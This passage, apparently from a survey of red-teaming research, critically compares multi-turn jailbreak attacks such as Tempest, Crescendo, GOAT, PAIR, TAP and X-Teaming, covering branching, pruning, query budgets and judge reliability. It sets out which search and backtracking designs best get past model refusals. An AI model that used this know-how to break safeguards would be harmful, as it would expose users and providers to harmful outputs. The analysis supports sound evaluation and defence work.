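A third danger is that pruning removes conversations that start slowly. The tree that keeps five nodes prunes three times, after the second, third and fourth turns. If a conversation that would eventually succeed has an 80% chance of surviving each round, it has a 51% chance of surviving all three.

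Data from Li and colleagues show that an attack can start slowly and still finish ahead. They ran several versions of a four-round linear attack against Llama 3. One version had a success rate of 6% after two rounds and 96% after four, while another had 42% after two rounds and 86% after four. Harmfulness scores on a five-point scale followed the same pattern, rising from 1.20 to 4.54 for the first version and from 2.48 to 3.74 for the second. A search that kept only the version with the better results after two rounds would have dropped the one that finished ahead. However, these figures are averages over many goals on an old target, and a real tree search would compare individual conversations.

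### More replies, more false successes

The restart formula also applies to the judge's mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless replies harmful, and its errors are independent. If the target never produces a harmful reply, 16 conversations judged only on the last reply will produce at least one false success 15% of the time. If the judge labels all 80 replies, as it does in the pruned tree, the chance rises to 55%. Restarts with a verdict on every reply have the same problem, so a fair comparison has to use the same number of verdicts for both attacks.

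Real errors are not fully independent, and a judge will rarely mistake a flat refusal for a success, so 55% is probably too high, but the effect is still large enough to matter. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) required an attack to receive ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, and measured success fell by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, target and judge. PAIR, for instance, fell from 96% to 80%, although the ranking of PAIR, TAP and simple repeated sampling did not change. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because the set of prompts was small and the targets were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

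The drop disappeared when Monteuuis and colleagues removed the randomness from the judge's verdicts. A judge without randomness gives repeatable results, but it can still be wrong and make the same mistake all ten times. A tester needs a different judge or a person to confirm a success found deep in a tree.

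## End-to-end tests of branching attacks

An end-to-end test runs a complete attack on a target model and counts the goals for which the judge records a success. The result depends on the combination of the attacker model and its instructions, the search, the query budget and the judge. If a branching attack beats a linear one in such a test, the reason may be branching or any of the other parts.

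### Tempest against Crescendo and GOAT

Zhou and Arel tested Tempest against GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-70B on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests. Conversations lasted at most five turns. Mixtral, an open model, wrote the attacks, and a judge based on GPT-4 scored the replies. The success rates are dated, but their claim that tree search achieves more goals than repeated linear attacks, with fewer queries, is still worth checking.

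On GPT-4, Tempest succeeded on 97% of goals with 48.2 queries on average. The two linear attacks, Crescendo and GOAT, succeeded on 70.9% and 87.9%, with ten attempts per goal and a listed 60 queries. The last column of the table below, which is not in the paper, gives the highest mean number of queries the linear attacks could have used if they had stopped at their first success.

| Target | Attack | Success, one attempt | Success, ten attempts | Queries listed | Highest mean with early stopping |
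|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crescendo | 40.0% | 80.4% | 60 | 38 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | GOAT | 55.7% | 91.6% | 60 | 30 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Tempest | 100% | – | 44.0 | – |
| GPT-4 | Crescendo | 31.7% | 70.9% | 60 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | GOAT | 46.6% | 87.9% | 60 | 35 |
| GPT-4 | Tempest | 97% | – | 48.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Crescendo | 28.0% | 77.0% | 60 | 45 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | GOAT | 55.0% | 91.0% | 60 | 30 |
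| Llama-3.1-70B | Tempest | 92% | – | 51.8 | – |

### Is the tree cheaper?

Sixty queries is the full budget of ten attempts at six queries each. A tester who checks the result after every conversation would stop at the first success and often use far fewer. Against GPT-4, Crescendo succeeded on the first attempt for 31.7% of goals. Those goals take 6 queries and the others at most 60, so the mean is at most 0.317 × 6 + 0.683 × 60, or about 43. The same calculation for GOAT gives about 35. Both figures are below Tempest's 48.2, and the linear attacks also use fewer queries on the other two targets.

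On GPT-4, they use fewer queries but also reach fewer goals. The difference in success is much smaller on Llama-3.1-70B, where GOAT reached 91% of goals with at most 30 queries on average and Tempest reached 92% with 51.8.

The comparison depends somewhat on how one treats failed goals. Zhou and Arel give Tempest's figure per successful attack. If they averaged over successful goals only, the corresponding limits on GPT-4 fall to 36 for Crescendo and 31 for GOAT. If the tester instead divides all queries, including those used on failed goals, by the number of successes, the limits rise to about 60 and 40. Crescendo could then need more queries per success than Tempest.

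All these limits assume that any goal not achieved on the first attempt takes all ten, which is too pessimistic. Fitting a Beta distribution, as Feng and colleagues do, to the success rates after one and ten attempts gives a more realistic mean on GPT-4 of about 29 queries per goal for Crescendo and 20 for GOAT. If the same curve held beyond ten attempts, GOAT would succeed on 97% of goals with a limit of about 55 attempts per goal and a mean of roughly 35 queries. This estimate is extrapolated from two numbers, and it fails if there are goals on which GOAT can never succeed. Still, the published figures don't establish that the tree needs fewer queries for equal success.

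They do contain better evidence for its coverage. If every goal were equally hard and attempts were independent, the first-attempt rates on GPT-4 would imply 98% success after ten attempts for Crescendo and nearly 100% for GOAT. The reported rates are far lower, so the goals must differ in difficulty, and these two attacks seldom or never achieve a minority of them. Tempest achieved some of those. With 100 goals, its nine-point lead over GOAT on GPT-4 is probably not due to chance, but its one-point lead on Llama easily could be.

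### Other reasons for the difference

Branching is only one of several differences between Tempest and its baselines. The paper also gives two definitions of success. In one passage, an attack succeeds if any reply scores 10 out of 10 or if the scores in a conversation add up to more than some threshold. In another, only a 10 counts. Under the looser rule, five replies that score 4 each might count as a success although none of them is fully harmful. Tempest keeps the branches with the highest totals, so this rule would give it an advantage over an attack that ignores the total. The pseudocode records a success only at 10, which suggests but doesn't prove that the experiments used the stricter rule.

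Tempest's tree search may also benefit more from the judge than GOAT does. Tempest appears to guide its search with scores from the same judge that decides whether an attack succeeded, so the search can exploit that judge's mistakes. GOAT uses no judge during the conversation, which, as Pavlova and colleagues point out, also saves model calls.

The five-turn limit puts Crescendo at a different disadvantage, because it leaves little room for gradual escalation. Pavlova and colleagues ran their own version of Crescendo under the same limit and found that it needed more turns than GOAT to reach its best success rate.

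The GPT-4 baseline results are 70.9% and 87.9%, but one set of ten attempts on each of 100 goals should give a whole-number percentage, as all of the Llama results do. The GPT-4 figures may be averages over several sets of attempts, some runs may be missing, or the figures may come from a different experiment. Pavlova and colleagues reported 88% for GOAT on GPT-4-Turbo after ten attempts, using their own attacker model and Llama 3 70B as the judge. Zhou and Arel write that all methods used the same attacker model, and the similarity between 87.9% and 88% could be a coincidence. If they reused the older figure, the comparison would mix two attackers and two judges.

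According to the paper's acknowledgements, Zochi, the AI system that devised Tempest, also ran the experiments and wrote the text, while people checked the results and code. This doesn't justify dismissing the results, but it makes small inconsistencies worth noting. One table lists the 97% result under GPT-4, and another lists it under GPT-4 Turbo. The text gives TAP's result on GPT-4 as 36% "even with transfer learning techniques", but the paper's table lists 59% for the transfer version.

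### What counts as a query

Comparisons of query counts across papers are even less reliable, because papers count different calls. Zhou and Arel count six queries for a linear attack's attempt of at most five turns. Six is too few to include a separate call to the attacker model at each turn, so their figures probably cover only messages to the target. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) reports an average of 7.9 queries for its own attack, about five times fewer than Tempest's 40 to 50. It says that the other methods' figures include calls to the attacker model, which is probably wrong for Tempest, and its own 7.9 excludes calls to its judges.

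The difference can be large. The replication described next reports more than 97,000 queries, or about 98 per goal, but only 31,208 of them went to the target models. The rest went to the attacker model and the judge. The figure to compare with Tempest's 48.2 is therefore 31 queries per goal. Using 98 would wrongly suggest that newer models take twice as many queries to break.

Zhang and colleagues found that success rates partly reflect how much search the tester allowed. Attacks tested with different budgets are therefore hard to compare on quality, even when testers count queries carefully.

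### A replication on ten newer models

*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (Young, 2025) ran Tempest's published code against ten models from eight developers in December 2025. Each model was tested on the same 100 JailbreakBench goals, with up to six branches and five turns per branch. Only a score of 10 out of 10 counted as a success. The runs took 14 days and cost about $2,400.

The attack succeeded 96% to 100% of the time against six models and 42% to 78% of the time against four. Its success rate over all 1,000 combinations of model and goal was 83.9%. The right-hand column shows Young's count of messages to each target, divided by 100.

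| Target | Success rate | Messages to the target per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 7.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | 99% | 24.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 97% | 12.7 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 96% | 33.2 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 78% | 80.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 73% | 79.7 |
| MiniMax M2 | 55% | 42.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 42% | 28.0 |

The message counts are better evidence about branching than the success rates are. Mistral Large 3 received 115 messages for 100 goals, so in nearly every case the first message was enough. When a tree attack succeeds at its first node, it hasn't searched, and a linear attack with the same opening would also have succeeded. The 100% success rate therefore reflects the attacker model's opening messages, the target and the judge. Gemma 3 is a similar case. Branching can have made a substantial difference only on the models that took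 many messages, and even there restarts might have worked just as well. Young ran no linear attack on any of the ten models, so the data don't show whether branching helped.

The attacks achieved 19 goals on all ten models, 79 on at least eight, and only three on five or fewer. No goal failed on every model. A goal that an attack fails to achieve on one model is therefore usually achievable on another, which suggests that difficulty depends on the model as well as the request.

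Young's replication changed too much of the original test to support Young's conclusion that Tempest has remained effective on models released since then. Young used DeepSeek V3.1, a 671-billion-parameter model, as the attacker and calls it comparable to the original attacker, which Young identifies as GPT-4 but was actually Mixtral. A stronger attacker could have hidden an improvement in the targets' resistance. Young also gives the original result on Llama-3.1-70B as 97%, while Zhou and Arel report 92%. The success rates Young attributes to them for PAIR (17%) and TAP (10%) do not match their tables either.

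The range of targets is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The list includes two OpenAI models and one Google model, all open-weight, but none of the closed flagship models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Young reached the models through Ollama, a service that routes requests to them, and could not separate a model's behaviour from the effects of any filter a provider had added.

### How far to trust the verdicts

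DeepSeek V3.1 generated the attacks, gave the main verdicts and was also one of the ten targets, so its 99% success rate against itself calls for particular caution.

As a check, Young had a second model, Llama Guard 3, assess a random sample of 500 conversations. The two models agreed on 78.8% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.537, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. DeepSeek flagged 74 conversations as harmful that Llama Guard passed, and Llama Guard flagged 32 that DeepSeek passed. If Llama Guard was right in every dispute, DeepSeek overstated the share of harmful conversations in the sample by 8.4 percentage points. This figure isn't a proper correction, because Llama Guard also makes mistakes and Young had no human verdicts to settle the disagreements.

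A judge that labels responses harmful too readily makes attacks look more successful than they are. Young is therefore wrong to call DeepSeek's tendency "conservative" and to say that it strengthens the findings. An error of this size would leave most of the differences between the top and the bottom of the table, but it could easily change the order of GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-OSS 120B, which are five points apart.

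Young reports an average of 22.7 turns to a successful jailbreak on MiniMax M2 and 17.2 on Kimi K2 Thinking, although no branch could exceed five turns. Both numbers equal the total stored turns divided by all 100 goals, including those where the attack failed. They evidently include turns from several branches, so they don't measure how long a conversation has to be for a jailbreak to succeed.

### Does extended reasoning help?

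The most striking contrast is between two versions of Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The attack succeeded on 97% of goals against the standard version and on 42% against Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. The 55-point gap is too large to come from chance or from a judge error of a few points. Young recommends considering extended reasoning as a safeguard for high-risk uses.

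The gap may still overstate the benefit, because the search seems to have stopped early on Kimi K2 Thinking. A failed search should use the whole budget, so the model with the most failures should also have received the most messages. Kimi K2 Thinking had the most failures but received only 28 messages per goal, while GPT-OSS 20B, with less than half as many failures, received 80. Even if the 42 successes against Kimi K2 Thinking had taken no messages, the 58 failures could have averaged at most about 48 each. The search probably pruned every branch and stopped, as expected if the model gave flat refusals that all scored near the bottom of the scale. Failed calls to the model could also explain the low count.

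If early pruning was the cause, the 42% measures how the Thinking version fares against a search that discards low-scoring branches. Restarts with the same budget would have kept going and might have succeeded more often. The early stop helps the defender against this attack, but an attacker could remove it by changing the pruning rule.

Young describes the two versions as identical in architecture, size and training data. They are separate models, though, and any further training that Moonshot gave the Thinking version would also contribute to the gap. The test included only one such pair.

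Young cites other results that point in different directions. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 35% of the time against the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and 39% of the time against its counterpart without reasoning, so reasoning helped only slightly. Another attack, which targets the visible reasoning, cut refusals from 98% to below 2%. Young suggests that reasoning helps a model recognise a general attack but gives a specialised one something extra to exploit. That would fit all three results, though nobody has tested it on one set of models.

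### PAIR against TAP

PAIR and TAP allow a closer comparison of linear and branching search, since TAP began as an extension of PAIR. Guo and colleagues ran both as baselines on the same 200 HarmBench goals, with GPT-4o as the final judge. On six closed models, PAIR succeeded on 12.8% of goals on average and TAP on 18.2%. On six open models, the averages were 22.3% and 26.6%. TAP did better on ten of the twelve models, though on GPT-OSS 20B it led by only one goal. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-8B and o3-mini, where PAIR succeeded on 11.5% of goals and TAP on 6.5%.

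Both attacks took around 40 queries, so a larger budget doesn't obviously explain TAP's lead. Pruning might, but TAP adds pruning and branching together, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Both attacks also search for a single prompt, so the results don't directly apply to attacks that search trees of conversations, such as Tempest.

In the same experiment, a better attacker model made far more difference than the change from PAIR to TAP. The attacker model that Guo and colleagues had trained with a tree succeeded on 82.7% of goals on the closed models, following one conversation at a time and using about three queries.

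### Tests on models from 2026

In October 2026, Tan, Hsu and colleagues repeated the comparison of PAIR and TAP in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, with a limit of ten queries to the target. Both attacks used Mixtral as the attacker model. Two independent evaluators judged the results: the HarmBench classifier, which gives a yes-or-no verdict, and StrongREJECT, which scores from 0 to 1 how useful a reply is for the harmful purpose. The results for the closed models and in the first row below are based on 100 goals from AdvBench, an older set of harmful requests. MaliciousInstruct is another such set.

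| Target | PAIR, success | TAP, success | PAIR, usefulness | TAP, usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models, AdvBench | 58.8% | 72.6% | 0.716 | 0.725 |
| Five open models, MaliciousInstruct | 78.8% | 87.0% | 0.796 | 0.794 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 39% | 67% | 0.597 | 0.634 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 22% | 62% | 0.523 | 0.623 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 2% | 15% | 0.222 | 0.207 |

The tree wins on every model under the HarmBench classifier, and by a wide margin on the two 2026 models, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Claude-Haiku-5.5. Its advantage in usefulness scores is clear on Gemini, small on GPT-4.1-mini, and absent on Claude and the open models. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the two evaluators measure different things. TAP may produce more replies that the classifier counts as successful without making the average reply much more useful. But two testers who each used only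 one of the evaluators could disagree about whether a tree is worth using on Claude.

The query budget may also favour TAP. Tan and colleagues cut longer runs off after ten queries, which favours an attack that tries many alternatives early over one that improves slowly. TAP also screens its drafts before sending them, so it can write more drafts than PAIR for the same ten queries.

Both studies attacked GPT-4.1-mini, but their success rates differ widely. In the test by Guo and colleagues, PAIR succeeded on 16% of goals and TAP on 25%, with around 40 queries. In the test by Tan and colleagues, PAIR succeeded on 39% and TAP on 67%, with only ten queries. More queries can't have lowered the rates, so the difference must come from the goals, the attacker models, the judges or other details of the setup. The absolute rates therefore mean little outside their own experiment, but TAP did better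 than PAIR in both.

Tan and colleagues also introduced a branching attack. It runs several searches in parallel and can restart a stalled one from the best state any of them has found. It succeeded on 66% of goals on Gemini, 78% on GPT-4.1-mini and 19% on Claude, which is 4 to 11 points above TAP. It used a different judge to steer the search and a different rule for choosing the next step, so this lead is better evidence for the whole design than for the shape of the tree.

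Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Claude-Haiku-5.5 belong to the smaller, cheaper lines of their families. There appears to be no published end-to-end test of a conversation tree like Tempest on the flagship models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from a linear attack in *ADVERSA* (2026), where an attacker model held five adaptive conversations with each of three flagship models from the start of the year. It succeeded twice against Claude Opus 4.6, once against Gemini 3.1 Pro and once against GPT-5.2. Three of the four successes came in the first round, before the attacker had any reply to adapt to. The attacker model refused to write three of the messages meant for Gemini, which made Gemini look somewhat safer than it was. Five conversations per model are too few to rank the models, because two successes in five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

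## Experiments that vary the branching

A researcher can find out what branching contributes to an attack by changing only the branching. Few experiments do this cleanly. Some also change the number of messages, and others measure how an attacker model learns rather than how effective a search is as an attack.

### One branch against five

Zhou and Arel ran Tempest on GPT-4 with different numbers of branches. It succeeded on 41% of goals with one branch and 97% with five. The rest of the attack apparently stayed the same, so a stronger attacker model or a more lenient judge can't explain the 56-point rise. With one branch, Tempest is an ordinary linear attack, and its success rate is between those of Crescendo and GOAT when each gets a single attempt.

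But more branches also mean more messages. The full search averaged 48.2 messages on GPT-4. Zhou and Arel do not give a figure for the one-branch version, but if it wrote one message per turn, it sent at most five. If so, the full search sent almost ten times as many, which would help any attack.

Ten independent runs of the one-branch version would take at most 50 messages. If every goal were equally hard, they would succeed on 99.5% of goals, slightly more than the tree. Real goals differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower. GOAT had a similar success rate on one attempt and reached 87.9% after ten. If restarts help the one-branch version about as much, the tree probably beats them at the same budget, but GOAT is a different attack, and the branch-count test included no restarts.

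Extra branches give the attack more chances, let the judge choose which conversations to continue, and let one conversation supply material for another. They also produce more replies that the judge could wrongly score as successes. Zhou and Arel did not vary these effects separately, so their test shows that Tempest depends on having several branches, but not that branches are a better use of messages than restarts. They acknowledge that the best number of branches depends on the computing budget.

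### A tree that trains the attacker

DialTree uses its tree only in training. Guo and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from 2024, and trained it to write attacks in two stages. In the first, the model learned the format and some basic approaches from 397 example conversations. In the second, it trained on 500 harmful goals by attacking a much smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B.

For each goal, the attacker model built a tree of conversations up to five turns deep, with four alternative messages at each point, and the training kept at most 32 of these conversations. The learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares the rewards of the conversations kept for the same goal. It then makes the attacker model more likely to write messages like those in the higher-reward conversations and less likely to write ones like those in the lower-reward conversations.

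Guo and colleagues turned off tree search for the main evaluation to limit the cost and the number of messages to each target, since providers may block clients who exceed a quota or repeatedly trigger safety rules. The method could also search a tree at test time, but they report no results for that.

### Branching, pruning and depth in training

For most of their tests of individual components, Guo and colleagues used a smaller setup with 200 training goals and two alternatives per node. The table shows success rates on three targets from 2024 or earlier. Each row describes a difference in training, and the last column is the average of the other three.

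| Training of the attacker model | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example conversations only | 51% | 58% | 50.5% | 53.2% |
| Separate conversations, both filters | 59% | 81% | 59% | 66.3% |
| Tree, both filters | 71.5% | 86.5% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| Tree, no format filter | 62.5% | 75.5% | 58.5% | 65.5% |
| Tree, no topic filter | 61.5% | 83% | 63.5% | 69.3% |
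| Tree, neither filter | 47% | 69.5% | 37% | 51.2% |

Training with a tree of conversations instead of separate ones raised the average by 9.8 points. Across a wider set of ten targets, it rose from 68.7% to 77.3% on the five closed models and from 68.8% to 77.3% on the five open ones. Guo and colleagues write that the tree version did better on every target, but both versions scored 67% on Gemini-2.0-Flash.

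The tree also uses fewer practice messages. Two alternatives per turn over five turns produce 32 finished conversations from 62 messages, while 32 separate conversations take 160. Both counts are upper limits, because both versions drop bad conversations and stop successful ones early. Still, extra practice against the target probably doesn't explain the tree's extra success, as it might in the Tempest test.

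The variation between training runs is a more serious problem. When Guo and colleagues trained the attacker five times with different random seeds, the standard deviation ranged from 3 points on GPT-4.1-mini to 10.8 on Grok-4. They give only one figure per target when comparing the tree with separate conversations. If they trained each version only once, all ten targets faced the same two attacker models, and an unlucky run could have lowered several results together. The tree probably helps, but its benefit could be much smaller or larger than nine points.

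Four alternatives worked better than two in their test of the branching factor, which they plot without listing the values. Their other tables allow a rough comparison at 500 training goals. The success rate rose from 68.5% with two alternatives to 81.5% with four on Llama-3.1-8B, from 83.5% to 85% on Mistral-7B, and from 51% to 86% on GPT-4o. The GPT-4o increase deserves little weight, because the two-alternative version scored 77.5% on that model with only 200 training goals. The wider tree may also use far more practice messages, up to 340 per goal if the training removes nodes only after the target has replied.

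The filters mattered more than the branching. Without either filter, the tree did worse than separate conversations that used both, and no better than the attacker model had done before any practice. The format filter, which discards malformed messages, was needed because the attacker model tended to stop following the format during training. Without a further safeguard, more than 70% of its outputs became invalid. Both filters keep useless examples out of the training data. Neither reacts to refusals, so these results provide no evidence on whether pruning like Tempest's helps.

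Without branching at test time, success also rose as the maximum conversation length went from one turn to five, then fell slightly at seven. The maximum length affects the attack as well as the learning, because a longer conversation gives the attacker more chances during the test. In the main evaluation, also without branching at test time, the share of conversations with a fully harmful reply at a given turn rose from 26.1% at the first turn to 60% at the fourth, then stayed level.

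Restarting the trained attacker was already very effective. On four of the targets, it succeeded on 85.1% of goals with one conversation, 98.6% with three and 99.5% with five. On Claude-4-Sonnet, five conversations raised its success rate from 71% to 96.5%. Tree search at test time could hardly have reached more goals on these models, which date from 2025 or earlier, though it might have used fewer messages.

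### What a single conversation can gain

Li and colleagues measured how much a linear attack can improve without branching. They compared direct requests, rewording after a refusal, and an organized conversation that began with safe, related topics. The organized conversation succeeded on 96% of goals on Llama 3, 82% on DeepSeek-V3, 71% on GPT-4o and 44% on Llama-3.3-70B. On GPT-4o, rewording reached only 18%, barely more than a direct request.

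Rewording was allowed up to ten retries and the organized conversation up to ten turns, so the 53-point difference on GPT-4o doesn't come from sending more messages. The difference is almost as large as the rise from one branch to five in Tempest, but the two figures are hard to compare directly because the targets and judges differ.

Organization may not explain the whole difference. Rewording leaves the earlier refusals in the history, which may have made that attack less effective. The organized attack also uses an attacker model to reword messages and write connecting turns, so it both follows a plan and adapts.

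Li and colleagues varied the number of routes ActorAttack used to reach the same goal from one to five. Its success rose and then levelled off as they added routes. In a separate test with three routes, they removed the reasoning chains that connect the messages within each route. Success fell substantially on all three targets, and they conclude that the chains contribute more than the variety of routes.

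That ranking depends on the size of the changes compared. Removing a component entirely is a bigger change than going from three routes to four, and a test that went from three routes to one might give a different result. The extra routes also aren't branches in the strict sense. ActorAttack counts as successful if any route succeeds, and Li and colleagues class it as a single-trajectory method. Its curve is better evidence about restarts with different settings than about a search that uses results from one conversation to guide another.

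Their test of X-Teaming, an attack in which several attacker models plan and write the messages, bears more directly on how to choose among alternatives. One version followed a single fixed plan, another chose among several plans by numerical scores, and the last let an attacker model read the whole history and choose. All had the same limits on turns and retries.

| Target | One fixed plan | Choice by score | Choice by a model that reads the history |
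|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77% | 81% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 54% | 64% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 47% | 60% | 70% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 27% | 34% | 47% |

Generating alternatives and choosing between them by score added 8.5 points on average, and switching to a model that reads the history added another 14.5. Li and colleagues warn that each step changed several things together, so these figures do not isolate the effect of the selection method. They are consistent with the earlier evidence that scores are a poor guide to which conversation will succeed. A tree search that ranks nodes by score alone may leave much of the information in the replies unused.

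### How much history a late message needs

A tree saves messages by sharing the early turns of its conversations. This saving matters less if the early turns do little to make later messages work. In *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026) tested whether early turns contribute by deleting early messages from attacks that had already succeeded.

They kept the last *k* attacker messages unchanged and sent them in a new conversation, where the target wrote new replies. The effective horizon is the smallest *k* for which the new conversation reached a score of at least *v* − *ε*, where *v* is the original conversation's score and *ε* is a small tolerance. Dividing the effective horizon by the original number of messages gives the share of the history that the attack still needs.

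In conversations of three or more turns, the average share of messages needed was about 50% to 60% for both X-Teaming and TROJail, an attack that uses a trained attacker model. In a larger test of X-Teaming with 1,500 goals, the 111 attacks that succeeded at the fifth turn needed an average of 51% of their messages, or between two and three of the five. Judging from the averages for successful two-turn attacks, the last message alone was enough in 54% of cases for X-Teaming and 64% for TROJail.

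The last message of an attack is not always enough to reproduce its score. In one published example, an attack reached the top score of 5 on its fifth turn. The fifth message alone scored 4 in a new conversation, while the fourth and fifth together scored 5, so the first three were not needed.

These horizons may be somewhat too short because replies vary between runs, so a short sequence can pass on one lucky reply. Wei and colleagues recommend repeated replays for a more reliable estimate. An attack has no effective horizon if none of the tested sequences recovers its score, so an average of horizons cannot include such attacks.

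The early messages may also have been necessary for finding the later ones, and another experiment by Wei and colleagues supports this. TROJail's training normally gives every message in a successful conversation the same credit for the result. Reducing the credit for messages before the effective horizon improved success within three attempts by an average of 6.9 points across nine combinations of target and test set. Removing that credit made results worse in four of the nine. The attacker model thus seems to learn something useful from early messages even when an attack can succeed without showing them to the target.

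This distinguishes two reasons for a tree search to keep an opening. The attack may work only if the opening is in the target's context, so new branches have to continue from it. Or the opening may matter only for what the attacker learned from it, which a shared memory can carry into a new conversation. The effective-horizon results suggest that, for about half of the history, carrying over what the attacker learned is often enough.

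### Going back to the best turn

Wei and colleagues also tested where to continue after an attack stalls, a choice that arises constantly in tree search. They ran X-Teaming and ActorBreaker, another multi-turn attack, on 159 HarmBench goals and six targets, including the 2026 models GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each attack had five turns, and those that failed received up to five more. The extra turns continued from the end of the conversation, from the highest-scoring turn with its full history, or from that turn with only the shortest history that recovered its score.

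The first three rows below show how many percentage points the extra turns added to the success rate, averaged over the six targets. The last row is a calculated upper limit for starting a completely new conversation, which they did not test. If *p* is the success rate of the first attempt, an independent second attempt can add at most *p*(1 − *p*), and it adds less when some goals are harder than others.

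| Use of the extra five turns | X-Teaming | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the end | 8.8 | 14.2 |
| Return to the best turn, full history | 10.5 | 14.2 |
| Return to the best turn, shortened history | 17.4 | 19.2 |
| New conversation, calculated upper limit | 17.5 | 15.6 |

Returning to the best turn with its full history gained almost nothing over continuing the conversation. Shortening the history added about seven points for X-Teaming and five for ActorBreaker. Wei and colleagues attribute this difference to the history alone, but their procedure also draws new replies from the target while it looks for a short sequence that works. It keeps a sequence that scores at least as well as the original, so some of the gain could come from the extra draws.

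The extra replays didn't raise the total number of messages for X-Teaming, because the attack then finished sooner. It used 16.3 messages per goal with the shortened history and 16.6 with the full one. ActorBreaker used 8.6 messages with the shortened history instead of 6.1, about 40% more, so a fair test would have allowed the other methods more messages too.

If goals were about equally hard, starting a new conversation might have helped X-Teaming as much as returning with a shortened history did. Goals are seldom equally hard, so a new conversation would probably have helped less. The comparison is clearer on GPT-5.6 Luna, where a new conversation could have added at most about 12 points for X-Teaming and 8 for ActorBreaker, while returning with a shortened history added 20 and 16.

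This experiment tests backtracking along a single line. A tree search would also keep several nodes open and try several continuations from each. But it normally continues from high-scoring nodes with their full histories, and doing that barely helped here. The case for tree search therefore rests mostly on the number and variety of continuations it tries, and on what the attacker model learns from them.

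## Comparisons under equal budgets and judges

A branching attack may score higher than another attack because it sent more messages or because its judge was more lenient. In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues published MT-JailBench, a benchmark that compares multi-turn attacks using the same message budget and the same judge.

### Five attacks on the same budget

The benchmark covers Crescendo, Chain of Attack, Foot-in-the-Door, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming. It tested all five on the same 159 HarmBench goals against GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Llama 3 models. The same open model wrote the messages for every attack, and conversations lasted at most five turns.

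Zhang and colleagues gave each attack two budgets. The larger one followed the attack's original design and allowed up to 50 interactions per goal, where an interaction is one message to the target and its reply. The smaller one allowed at most 10 interactions, with no restarts and no more than three retries per turn.

On GPT-5, the smaller budget cut Chain of Attack's success rate from 81.1% to 45.9% and X-Teaming's from 56.6% to 31.8%. Crescendo's stayed near 24%. The pattern was similar on the other targets.

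| Attack | Use of a larger budget | Average change with the smaller budget |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | More retries after refusals | +0.8 points |
| Foot-in-the-Door | More retries after refusals | −4.4 points |
| Chain of Attack | More retries and backtracks | −20.3 points |
| X-Teaming | New conversations with other strategies | −23.3 points |
| ActorBreaker | New conversations with other strategies | −29.3 points |

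The attacks that restart or backtrack lost the most because the smaller budget kept them from recovering from a bad conversation. X-Teaming went from as many as ten strategies per goal to one, and ActorBreaker from five to one. In this benchmark, Crescendo follows a single conversation and retries when the target refuses, so the smaller budget only reduced its retries from ten per turn to three. The seven extra retries per turn had not improved its results, which fits the earlier finding that rewording a refused request achieves little.

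Crescendo's success rate on GPT-4o was five points higher with the smaller budget. This is probably due to chance, so other differences of about five points deserve little weight.

Restarts also gained less than the restart formula predicts if all goals are equally hard. Under that assumption, five independent X-Teaming conversations on GPT-5, each with the smaller budget, would succeed on 85% of goals. With five times that budget, X-Teaming reached only 56.6%.

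The budgets may not be perfectly equal, because the main comparison may not have counted every message sent to the target. Chain of Attack compares some replies with what the target would have answered without the earlier conversation, and Foot-in-the-Door checks its opening message for a refusal. Zhang and colleagues removed the Foot-in-the-Door check in a later experiment because it contacted the target outside the benchmark's accounting.

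### Requiring three judges to agree

An attack's own judge normally determines whether it succeeded. Zhang and colleagues took the replies obtained under the larger budget and counted a success only if three judges all accepted it: the yes-or-no judges from Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door, and the five-point judge used by X-Teaming and ActorBreaker. The table shows the results on GPT-5 for every combination of budget and judging method.

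| Attack | Large budget, own judge | Small budget, own judge | Large budget, three judges | Small budget, three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

Under both controls, X-Teaming ranks first, Crescendo rises from last to second, and Foot-in-the-Door falls from second to last. Crescendo ranks first on the other three targets. A reader who relied on the first column alone would choose Chain of Attack and dismiss Crescendo.

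Success rates fell most for the two attacks that had used yes-or-no judges. A worked example in Chain of Attack's judging instructions counts a reply as harmful even though it refuses before offering some information. The five-point judge counts only full compliance as success, so part of the gap comes from partial compliance. Foot-in-the-Door's judge was especially lenient on its own attack, whose success rate was less than half as high under Chain of Attack's judge.

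If a stricter judge guided Chain of Attack, its success rate would probably fall by less than the drop from 81.1% to 20.8%. The attack stops when its own judge accepts a reply, even if a few more messages would have satisfied all three judges.

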